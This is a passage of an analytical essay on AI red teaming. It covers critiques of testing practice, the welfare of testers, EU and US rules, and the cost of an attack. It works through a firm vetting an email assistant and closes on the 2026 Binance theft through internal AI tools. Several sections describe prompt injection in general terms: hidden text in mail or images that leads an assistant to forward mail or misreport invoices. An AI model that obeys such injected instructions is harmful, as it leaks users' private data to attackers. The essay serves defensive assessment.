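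They trace part of the gap to a common training method. People rank a model's answers, a second model learns to predict those rankings, and developers use its predictions to train the first. The rankings may be inconsistent, and the second model may generalise from them incorrectly. Red teaming then finds only some of the resulting faults. They also cite work in which fewer than 100 additional training examples undid a model's safety training. A company that retrains a supplier's model on its own data therefore can't rely on the supplier's red-team report.

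This is a strong argument against promising safety but a much weaker one against testing. A practice that guarantees nothing can still make attacks harder, and Spelda and Stritecky themselves cite evidence that filters can make jailbreaks harder. Their criticism applies best to a company that says it red-teamed a model and expects the public to conclude that the model is safe.

### The neglect of whole systems

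Majumdar and colleagues complain that testers concentrate on individual models and pay too little attention to the software, organisations and people around them. They propose red teaming at seven stages: inception, design, data, development, deployment, maintenance and retirement. For instance, a team would ask at inception whether the problem needs AI, and at retirement what happens to stored data and to users who depended on the system.

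The technical part of this complaint never applied to everyone. Bullwinkel and colleagues describe attacks on complete systems, and CAISI, OpenAI and OWASP have also published tests or guidance that cover agents as well as models.

These examples do not address the social half. A red team could test every tool a bank's chatbot uses without anyone asking whether a chatbot should advise customers in debt. Majumdar and colleagues want managers, lawyers and risk staff to help raise such questions. This seems sensible for a high-risk product, but a company might do it equally well in an ordinary project review.

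The paper proposes the seven-stage scheme but reports no trial of it. Majumdar and colleagues acknowledge that the scheme would be hard to coordinate and that its supporting tools still need developing. They also concede that cybersecurity methods may not transfer well to systems whose behaviour varies from run to run.

Singh and colleagues similarly argue that trying prompts on a finished model is too narrow a form of red teaming. The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because two of the three people who wrote the seven-stage proposal belong to ARVA, which co-produced the interview study.

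### Unclear aims and weak comparisons

In December 2024 the Georgetown centre CSET held a workshop on AI testing for people from universities, government and companies. The workshop summary, CSET (2025), says that developers and the public often treat red teaming as an assurance, when the results show only what might happen under specific conditions. People also use the term for different activities, including tests of a model's capabilities, so a reader may not know whether a team was trying to defeat a safeguard or measure a capability.

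CSET recommends that organisers state what an exercise is meant to measure. If they want to test a model's safeguards, they should consider running the same exercise on a version without them, because they need both results to see how much the safeguards contribute.

Another suggestion is to measure how far testers must change a prompt to get past the safeguards on different versions of a model. Counting changed words or characters is easy and repeatable, but it may be a poor measure of how hard the new attack was to find. The automated tools in the Waterloo experiment passed such checks while repeating the same few tricks.

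Developers and outside testers now make some of the comparisons CSET wanted. Gray Swan ran the same set of attacks on two OpenAI models, and the UK AI Security Institute has timed its experts' attacks on successive systems. Comparing companies remains harder, for the same reasons that attack success rates are difficult to compare.

CSET also suggests releasing a product to a small group of users first, so that the red team can learn how people use it. This partly addresses the concern of a specialist in auditing algorithms, who told Singh and colleagues that testing before release does not capture real-world effects. A trial with a few hundred customers would still miss rare failures, and the company would need to protect those customers from common failures.

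### Who tests, and for which harms

Practitioners disagree about who is qualified to red-team AI systems. Singh and colleagues distinguish expertise in AI, in a field such as medicine, and in the culture of the people a system may offend or misrepresent. One interviewee was annoyed that companies hired people with no training in testing and trusted their results. Others said that ordinary users notice things specialists miss. At DEF CON, for example, a community college student asked a model about her small home town in India and got only a general answer.

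Specialists can also identify a misleading benchmark. A physician who also worked in machine learning said that good results on medical licensing questions do not really reflect the practice of medicine. But specialists are not a substitute for users. Although psychologists advised the Chinese team with the therapy system, standard psychological questionnaires often confused or annoyed people when a chatbot delivered them, so the team shortened the questionnaires.

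Many of the testers in China had little contact with users. When Ren and colleagues asked these testers who they were trying to protect, their answers included people who believe others easily, teenagers, and "only consumers" of the company's own platform. A team will struggle to decide which faults matter if it cannot name the people at risk.

Time also affects coverage. In the published exercises Feffer and Sinha examined, crowdsourced testers had about 30 to 50 minutes per task and tended to choose harms that were easy to produce. Two of the other exercises ran for six or seven months before release. Of the 104 research papers, 69 dealt only with risks whose definition people dispute, such as hate speech, and 19 only with risks that nearly everyone recognises, such as leaks of private information. Feffer and Sinha conclude that the disputed risks get too much attention. The count of papers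 doesn't show how companies divide their time, but a buyer could reasonably ask a vendor for the same breakdown.

A list of known harms can narrow a search, as a catalogue of attacks can. One practitioner observed that testers tend to fall back on such a list even when the organisers encourage them to look further. Another objected that a company's definition of harm can replace the judgement of the people it hired for their different perspectives.

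Majumdar and colleagues add that most testing has been in English. Microsoft's multilingual tests show that this has begun to change, but a vendor's results in four languages are weak evidence about other languages.

Testers' rank may matter as much as their background. In one Chinese government project, six junior testers faced 17 senior engineers, and in another the whole red team consisted of four part-time interns. Ren and colleagues describe red teams as consistently small, although their table lists teams of up to 50. Their claim that testers lack authority is more convincing, because an intern is badly placed to tell a senior engineer that a design is unsafe.

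### The strain on testers

People who test for harmful content may spend their days reading or watching it. *AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) compares them with content moderators, police investigators and journalists who cover distressing events. Prolonged exposure in such jobs can contribute to lasting psychological symptoms, changes in personal beliefs and substance abuse. Testers have the added burden of imagining harmful material before the model produces it. According to the paper, there has been little research on red teamers themselves, so the comparison supports precautions and further study but doesn't show how many testers are harmed.

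*When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025) points out that good testing often draws on the tester's own identity and experience. Someone who has faced racist abuse may quickly recognise subtle forms of it, but may also find it more painful to provoke a model into producing such abuse. The paper argues that employers should protect testers, and that testers also need techniques they can use themselves, because institutions change slowly and testers need help now.

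Most companies in the study by Ren and colleagues offered no formal psychological support. One tester said that staff had to look after their own mental health. Another participant, a woman at a technology company, said managers gradually moved the testing of AI-generated pornography from men to women. She said some men had complained about the effect on their lives or had left, and managers saw women as less likely to quit. This is one person's account of one workplace, and a study with only two women cannot show how common the pattern is. Employers can still check who ends up with the worst material and whether they can refuse it.

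Automation may not remove the problem. One participant pointed out that people still label disturbing examples to train the programs that do the sorting. If a program makes the attacks and people review only the apparent successes, the reviewers may see less material overall, but a higher proportion of it will be disturbing. The support that Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend for testers should therefore extend to reviewers and labellers, including those employed by contractors.

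### Independence, secrecy and the power to delay a release

An outside auditor should have no conflict of interest with the organisation under review. A red team usually works for the organisation and wants to improve it, so Singh and colleagues emphasise "independence of mind", the freedom to reach conclusions without pressure. The team needs to be close enough to understand the system without sharing the developers' assumptions.

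Participants in China described problems with red teams that are too close to developers. One said that testers who know how developers trained a model tend to look for faults where the developers expect them, and become less creative. Another recalled a manager who told testers to ignore any method already documented online, assuming the engineers would have fixed it. Teams should test that assumption, which takes little effort, rather than trust it.

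The developer usually hires and pays the testers, which creates a further conflict. A policy expert suggested to Singh and colleagues that governments and foundations could pay for some of the work. This would reduce the financial pressure on testers, but they would still need the developer's cooperation to examine an unreleased model.

Confidentiality agreements are meant to let a company share its model safely, but they can also keep findings from the company. Some outside testers who also campaigned on AI safety chose not to raise an issue with the company that had hired them, because they feared the agreement would then stop them from discussing it publicly.

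Publishing everything would cause other problems. Attackers could use the details before a repair was ready, and companies might order easier tests to avoid embarrassment. Singh and colleagues cite organisations that took certain machines offline before a penetration test. Computer security already has a compromise called coordinated disclosure, in which the finder tells the developer first and publishes after the developer has had time to act. Majumdar and colleagues propose adding centres that pass reports to other affected developers. The competition results support that idea, since attacks on one model often worked on others.

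A red team's influence depends on whether it can delay a release. Feffer and Sinha argue that internal teams may never recommend blocking one because of conflicts of interest, while outside teams may recommend it but often can't enforce it. They suggest combining the two, as long as the company must disclose what the testers recommended and how it responded.

A company can also decide before testing starts which findings would block a launch. The bank could write down that it will not launch its chatbot while any tester can obtain another customer's statement, and give the decision to an executive who is not responsible for the launch date. The testers would then report to someone with less reason to want the chatbot to pass.

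## What official bodies ask for and how a security leader can weigh the results

The law gives little help to a company that wants to decide in advance which findings should block a launch. European law requires adversarial testing only for the most powerful general-purpose models, US arrangements are mostly voluntary, and the agencies that recommend red teaming set no pass mark. Most firms that buy an AI product have to judge for themselves how much weight to give a red-team report.

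### Law and guidance

The EU's AI Act contains the clearest legal duty. Article 55 requires developers of general-purpose models "with systemic risk" to evaluate their models, "including conducting and documenting adversarial testing", to find and reduce those risks. The Act presumes that a model is in this category if it was trained with more than 10^25 arithmetic operations. The duty took effect on 2 August 2025, although developers of models already on the EU market by then have until August 2027 to comply. The Act gave the European Commission power to fine developers from 2 August 2026.

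A code of practice for these developers came out in July 2025. Signing it is voluntary, but signatories can use it to show that they comply with the Act. Signatories also agree to use evaluators from outside the company, which Article 55 does not require. They are exempt if the model is similar to one already shown to be safe, or if they have searched for qualified evaluators and found none.

The Act has separate rules for "high-risk" systems, such as those that score people's credit. Article 15 requires these systems to resist outsiders who try to change their behaviour by exploiting weaknesses, but does not name red teaming as the way to check. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that an amendment had postponed the high-risk duties to December 2027 and August 2028. A firm that only buys an email assistant for its staff would not normally fall under either set of rules.

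A US executive order of June 2026 called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release. The order disclaims any licensing requirement, but that same month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. Lawfare, a legal publication, argued in October that the framework amounts to licensing in practice. The Information reported in early November that the administration was refusing to release information on the framework. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much red teaming it involves, and a buyer should not treat the fact that a model has gone through it as a test result.

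NIST's work on agents has so far been mainly definitions, experiments and consultation. Its 2025 taxonomy defines agents and the attacks on them, and CAISI, which is part of NIST, ran the hijacking experiment and analysed competition data. In January 2026 CAISI asked for public comments on securing agents, and in February NIST announced an initiative on agent standards. None of this requires a private company to test anything, though a customer's contract can require it to follow a NIST document.

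### Whether AI needs its own kind of testing

CISA argues against building a separate testing regime for AI. In an agency blog post, which is advice and not a rule, Jonathan Spring and Divjot Singh Bawa place AI red teaming within the testing, evaluation, validation and verification that engineers have applied to software for more than four decades. They check whether older software shares three features that supposedly make AI different.

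Conventional software can also endanger people, meet unfamiliar conditions and behave unpredictably. In 1986, software flaws in the Therac-25, a radiotherapy machine, led to several deaths. The cause was a race condition, an error in which operations happen in the wrong order. Such errors are often hard to reproduce, and engineers can struggle to identify which lines of code to change. Designers of automatic brakes already have to plan for unfamiliar conditions, such as slick roads and unexpected pedestrians. Small changes in input can also have unpredictable effects. In 2021, the web server NGINX had a flaw that could let an attacker take control of the machine by changing a few bytes in the incoming data.

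The Therac-25 example is a useful corrective to Bullwinkel and colleagues' description of traditional security flaws as usually reproducible and explainable, because a race condition may be neither. Spring and Bawa are less convincing on unpredictability. They cite Rice's theorem to say that nobody can prove interesting properties of programs in general. The theorem rules out a single method that works for every program, but engineers can still prove things about particular programs. Engineers could also correct the faulty code once they had found the NGINX flaw, whereas developers can't fix a harmful answer that way.

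Spring and Bawa accept that the tools and technical details differ, but their main point is about organisation, and it is persuasive. A firm that runs AI testing as a separate project pays for two processes, and both teams can miss faults that lie between the model and the surrounding software. The firm would do better to record a prompt injection in the same system as any other security fault, with an owner and a deadline, and to delay a release for it on the same terms. However, a manager may take "AI is software" to mean that the existing test plan is enough. An ordinary plan may have no budget for testing against attackers who adapt, or for people to judge whether an answer is harmful.

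### Endorsement and evidence

Official support shows that red teaming has become accepted practice, but it is poor evidence that red teaming makes systems safer, because the bodies that endorse it mostly rely on one another and on the industry. In *AI Red Teaming: Advancing Safe and Secure AI Systems*, a July 2024 memo for the next US administration, MITRE states that industry practice and earlier executive action have "underscored the importance" of red teaming. The sources it cites for this include Microsoft's announcement of PyRIT, Google's account of its own red team, one of MITRE's own articles and President Biden's order. They also include a paper by Feffer, Sinha and their co-authors on whether red teaming is security theatre. Neither MITRE nor CISA compares red-teamed systems with similar systems that were not red-teamed.

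MITRE is enthusiastic about red teaming, but its memo warns that fixing the faults a red team finds makes a system "safer" in the risk areas investigated, not generically "safe". MITRE therefore recommends repeated tests throughout a system's life. It also wants independent parties to test high-risk systems before federal agencies buy them, and wants agencies to publish the reports where appropriate.

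A firm can apply MITRE's wording by naming the areas tested whenever it describes a result. A security chief can defend to a board the claim that "testers could not make the August version forward mail by hiding text in a message", but not the claim that "the assistant is safe". Even "safer" can be too generous. If testers find nothing, the developer has nothing to repair, so the firm learns something about the system but doesn't make it any safer.

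### The cost of an attack and the attacker's gain

Bullwinkel and colleagues say defenders should aim to make an attack cost more than it is worth to the attacker. This aim comes from ordinary computer security, and a firm can apply it with simple arithmetic.

Suppose a criminal spends F on developing a hidden prompt injection and can then send it to n firms at almost no further cost. If each firm falls for it with probability p, and a success is worth G to the criminal, the attack pays on average when

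n × p × G > F

If an attack costs $5,000 to develop and has a 2% chance of gaining $50,000, it earns an average of $1,000 against one firm, which doesn't cover the cost. Against 100 firms that use the same assistant, it earns an average of $100,000 in total. A firm can therefore be an attractive target even if nobody would have written an attack for it alone, and a product's popularity adds to the risk of using it.

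The formula also shows what a firm can change. A round of testing and repair that halves p cuts the criminal's expected income to $50,000, which is still ten times the cost. If the firms remove the assistant's permission to send mail, a success yields only a misleading summary worth $500. The expected income then falls to $1,000, and the attack no longer pays. These figures are invented, and a thorough repair might reduce p by far more than half. But a security chief often knows much more about what an assistant can reach than about how often it can be fooled.

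In January 2025, Bullwinkel and colleagues judged that most models took little effort to jailbreak, which they thought explained why real attackers seldom used more demanding methods. They cite a study in which Apruzzese and colleagues examined 100 web pages that appeared to have evaded a phishing detector. The attackers had relied on simple tricks, such as cropping an image or stretching a logo. Microsoft's red team likewise found that basic techniques often worked as well as mathematically sophisticated ones. Testing the simple attacks first is therefore sensible. The UK AI Security Institute's timings suggest that some jailbreaks have since become much more time-consuming, although automated attackers may make them quicker again.

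Law can make attacks harder and riskier. Bullwinkel and colleagues note that regulation can force firms to adopt stricter practices, and that criminal penalties deter some people. But trying to make attacks unprofitable has a weakness, because the attacker's gain and the victim's loss can be very different. Someone who deletes a firm's mail out of spite gains no money, and a government's hackers may spend more on an attack than any criminal business would. A firm should rank its risks by its own loss and use the attacker's gain to estimate how hard people will try.

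### Microsoft's design rule and the case for limits

Given the limits of language models, Bullwinkel and colleagues advise designers to assume that a model given untrusted input may output anything, including any private information also in its input.

An email assistant reads private mail and also receives untrusted input, since anyone who knows an employee's address can write to it. Under the rule, its designers should assume that an attacker already controls the text it produces, and ask where that text can go. If the assistant can send messages, the text can go to the attacker's inbox.

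Nobody can settle the question about the model, so the rule replaces it with several questions about ordinary software that engineers can answer. For example, they can prevent the assistant from sending mail outside the firm and check that restriction directly. If the restriction sits outside the model, it will hold whatever the attacker writes. Instructing the model not to send mail to strangers is much weaker, because a persuasive message may lead it to ignore the instruction.

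Lee Kwang-wook, a South Korean lawyer, reaches a similar position in *사상 최대 8조4000억 무단 인출, AI 사용했을까* (2026). He sees no reason why an assistant that summarises documents should have access to all customer data or be able to send material to any address. He recommends separate permissions for viewing and changing records, and for drafting and sending messages. He also warns against connecting a whole administrator account for convenience, since this widens the damage when something goes wrong.

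A security leader may want to fund limits of this kind before another round of red teaming. Ofcom's fictional exercise took 143 person-days, while removing a permission may take an engineer an afternoon. Another round tries more attacks on the same dangerous design, whereas removing the permission reduces the harm from every attack that depends on it, including attacks nobody has invented yet. It also makes the next test cheaper, because the red team has fewer routes to explore.

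An assistant that can't send mail saves its users less time, and staff who find it useless may paste confidential messages into another product. Limits can also have gaps. If the assistant may write only to known suppliers, an attacker who takes over a supplier's account can still receive the mail. Data might also leave by a channel the designers forgot, which is the kind of gap a red team is good at finding. The sensible order is to list what the assistant can read and do, remove what it doesn't need, and then pay people to attack what remains.

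The argument is also much weaker for harmful content. No permission setting will stop a chatbot from giving bad advice to a user in distress, because the product is meant to talk to users. A firm whose main concern is bad advice should put more of its money into testing and training.

Bullwinkel and colleagues hope that prompt injection will become less damaging, as buffer overflows have. Buffer overflows are programming errors that let attackers take over many machines in the early 2000s. They still occur, but layers of defence and safer design now prevent most of the damage. For AI, Bullwinkel and colleagues suggest layers that include cleaning inputs and training models to rank instructions by source, which they expect to reduce the risk without removing it.

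### A report of no successful attacks

Suppose a firm with 600 staff plans to switch on an email assistant in three weeks. The assistant will summarise messages, search the mailbox, and draft and send replies. In a short report, the vendor states that outside testers made 300 attempts at prompt injection over two weeks in August and that none succeeded. Before deciding whether to launch, the firm's security chief sends the vendor some questions.

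The chief first asks what the test covered, because a clean result is no help if the test looked in the wrong place. The vendor replies that the testers hid instructions in the text of messages, but the assistant will also read attachments, including pictures. In one of Microsoft's operations, a model that could read images usually refused harmful requests typed as text but often complied when the same sort of instruction appeared in a picture. The August result is therefore weak evidence about attachments. The chief also notices that the testers used all 300 attempts to try to make the assistant forward mail and never tried to make it misreport an invoice, which the finance department fears more.

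The version matters almost as much. The vendor moved to a newer, more capable model in October. That may have made the assistant harder to attack, but Microsoft's team found that the larger Phi-3 models were generally better at following instructions, and warned that this can make a model more susceptible to jailbreaks. CISA acknowledges that small configuration changes can considerably alter an AI system's output. The chief asks for a list of the model, standing instructions, filters and tools in both the tested product and the one on sale. MITRE proposes a similar record for government systems, called an AI bill of materials.

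The testers had an ordinary test mailbox and could see the assistant's full log. A real scammer would see much less, which makes the clean result more impressive. However, the test mailbox could send only to two addresses. The testers may have failed because of that restriction, which the firm did not plan to keep.

The vendor hired a specialist company to do the testing, so the chief asks who chose the targets and whether the vendor could edit the report. The testers' skill is harder to judge from outside, but the vendor mentions that in June the same people made the assistant forward mail six times. That is the most reassuring thing in the correspondence, because it shows that the testers could break this kind of product when it was weaker.

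The 300 attempts consist of 30 ideas, each worded ten ways. Because wordings of the same idea are similar, the upper bound on the success rate could be 2% or more rather than about 1%. If the firm receives 50 messages a month with this kind of attack, a 2% rate means an average of one success a month. The chief would have preferred a test that covered more ideas with fewer wordings of each.

A program counted an attempt as successful only if mail had left the test account. This check reliably detects forwarding, but it ignored the summaries, so an attack that showed the employee a false bank account number in a summary would have counted as a failure. The chief asks for the logs and has two colleagues read 50 of the summaries, which takes them an afternoon.

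The chief then asks what the vendor did after June. The vendor trained the model on the six successful attacks and added a filter. In August the testers replayed those attacks and also wrote new ones, which is a better test than replay alone. But neither repair changed what the assistant was allowed to do, so if someone finds a way past both, the mailbox is as exposed as it was in June.

These answers mean that the report describes an older version with tighter sending rules, attacked in one way for one purpose. They don't suggest that the vendor is dishonest or the product unusually weak. If the vendor had tested the current version, with sending fully enabled and attachments included, the chief could reasonably have allowed more at launch.

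The firm can keep its launch date by launching with fewer features. The chief turns off sending, so that employees have to copy a draft and send it themselves. The chief also makes links in summaries appear as plain text and excludes the finance and personnel mailboxes for now. These changes don't prevent a false summary, so staff must confirm any change of bank details by telephone, which they should do anyway. The firm spends the money set aside for repeating the August test on testing its own configuration instead, including attachments and invoices. The chief records that sending will stay off until that test is complete and the firm has closed any route by which mail could leave.

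The firm also decides what will prompt another test:

- a new model, or a change to the filters or standing instructions
- a new tool, permission or source of data
- an extension to mailboxes that are worth more to an attacker
- a published attack that works on a similar product or a better-defended one
- an incident, including one that an employee caught in time
- the passing of six months, since attackers improve even when the product stays the same.

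The vendor may change the model without telling its customers, so the contract needs a clause covering the first item. Lee recommends that contracts with AI suppliers also settle how soon the supplier must report an incident, which records it must provide, and who pays for repairs and damage.

### The Binance theft

On 29 October 2026 attackers took digital assets worth about $6.34 billion from Binance, a cryptocurrency exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Binance (2026) published its initial findings on 3 November and listed compromised internal AI tools among the attackers' techniques.

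The campaign began in June, long before the theft, when an engineer looking for an AI coding tool downloaded a tampered installer. Binance noticed, replaced the computer and changed the credentials, but the attackers had already learned about the engineer's role and colleagues. In September someone posing as a project director contacted another engineer through a genuine job site. According to EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the engineer went through two interviews and then downloaded a coding assignment to a work computer. The assignment contained malicious code that the computer's defences didn't detect.

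On 20 October the attackers used a compromised computer and Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of two engineers who worked on the exchange's wallets. On one device they found a token that let its holder install software on the company's servers. Nine days later they moved the assets by using unauthorised access to an internal service that signs transactions, which bypassed the normal withdrawal process.

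Public reports do not show whether anyone had red teamed the AI tools before the theft, or how the attackers used the tools. They may have used a prompt injection, or simply asked a tool for something the compromised computer's owner was entitled to get. The case is therefore not evidence that red teaming failed or that it would have prevented the theft.

Ori Segal, who runs the security company Cybore, said in The Jerusalem Post's *Binance hack exposed risk from its own AI tools, expert says* that the victim's AI tool was the only new element. The other steps were familiar, including a fake recruiter, reused credentials and an overly broad permission to install software. "None of it required a model," he said. Segal's company sells a product that detects suspicious activity in video calls, so he has some interest in publicizing fake interviews, but his description fits Binance's account.

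The theft reveals a gap in the questions about the email assistant, which all concerned a stranger sending a message from outside. The Binance attackers worked from an employee's computer, so a test against strangers could have found no problems and still missed the danger. The security chief should add a second actor to the scope, an intruder who has taken over a colleague's laptop, and ask what the assistant would find or do for that person. Microsoft's rule needs the same extension, since input from a trusted employee's account may come from somebody else. Lee, writing the day before Binance released its findings, says that a firm must check whether it allows the task as well as who has logged in.

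The advice to limit permissions would have helped more, although this is easy to say in hindsight. A token that could install less, or an AI tool that could not reach the wallet engineers' devices, would have removed one of the steps in the published sequence. Attackers with months to work might still have found another way in, so the most important limit would probably have been on the signing service. If it had refused any transfer from outside the withdrawal process, it could have stopped the theft however the attackers got in. Binance has since rebuilt the AI tools and the affected wallet system.

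Making the attack more expensive would have achieved little on its own. Binance says it detected and prevented 57 suspected North Korean attempts in 2026, and the attackers kept trying. With billions of dollars within reach, they could afford almost any cost. Binance could do more to reduce what the attackers gained. By 3 November, it and its partners had frozen or intercepted assets worth about $2.85 billion, around 45% of the total. Limiting how much money any one service could reach would have reduced the potential gain before the attack.

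Binance also had trouble stopping the theft after noticing it. It suspended withdrawals, but the attackers had already authorised their own program to move assets from one of the wallets, and that authorisation did not depend on Binance's withdrawal system. The last unauthorised transfer went through at 23:56 UTC, nearly four hours after the first. An attacker could similarly use an email assistant to create a rule that forwards all incoming mail, and the rule would keep working after the firm switched the assistant off. The security chief should therefore rehearse a shutdown before launch and check what remains active afterwards.

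Most of the attack happened outside the AI tools, which supports CISA's view that AI testing belongs within the wider security programme. A firm that spent its whole budget on attacking its assistant would have done nothing about the installer, the recruiter or the signing service. A traditional red team, told to start from one engineer's laptop and try to reach the wallets, would have had a better chance of finding the route.

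Bulusu (2026), in *Binance taps Google's Mandiant, others for security audit after $6.3bn breach*, reported on 24 November that Binance had hired the security firms Mandiant, SlowMist and Verichains to review its procedures. If the firms publish how the attackers used the AI tools, other companies will be better able to judge whether testing the model or tightening permissions would have been the better use of money.
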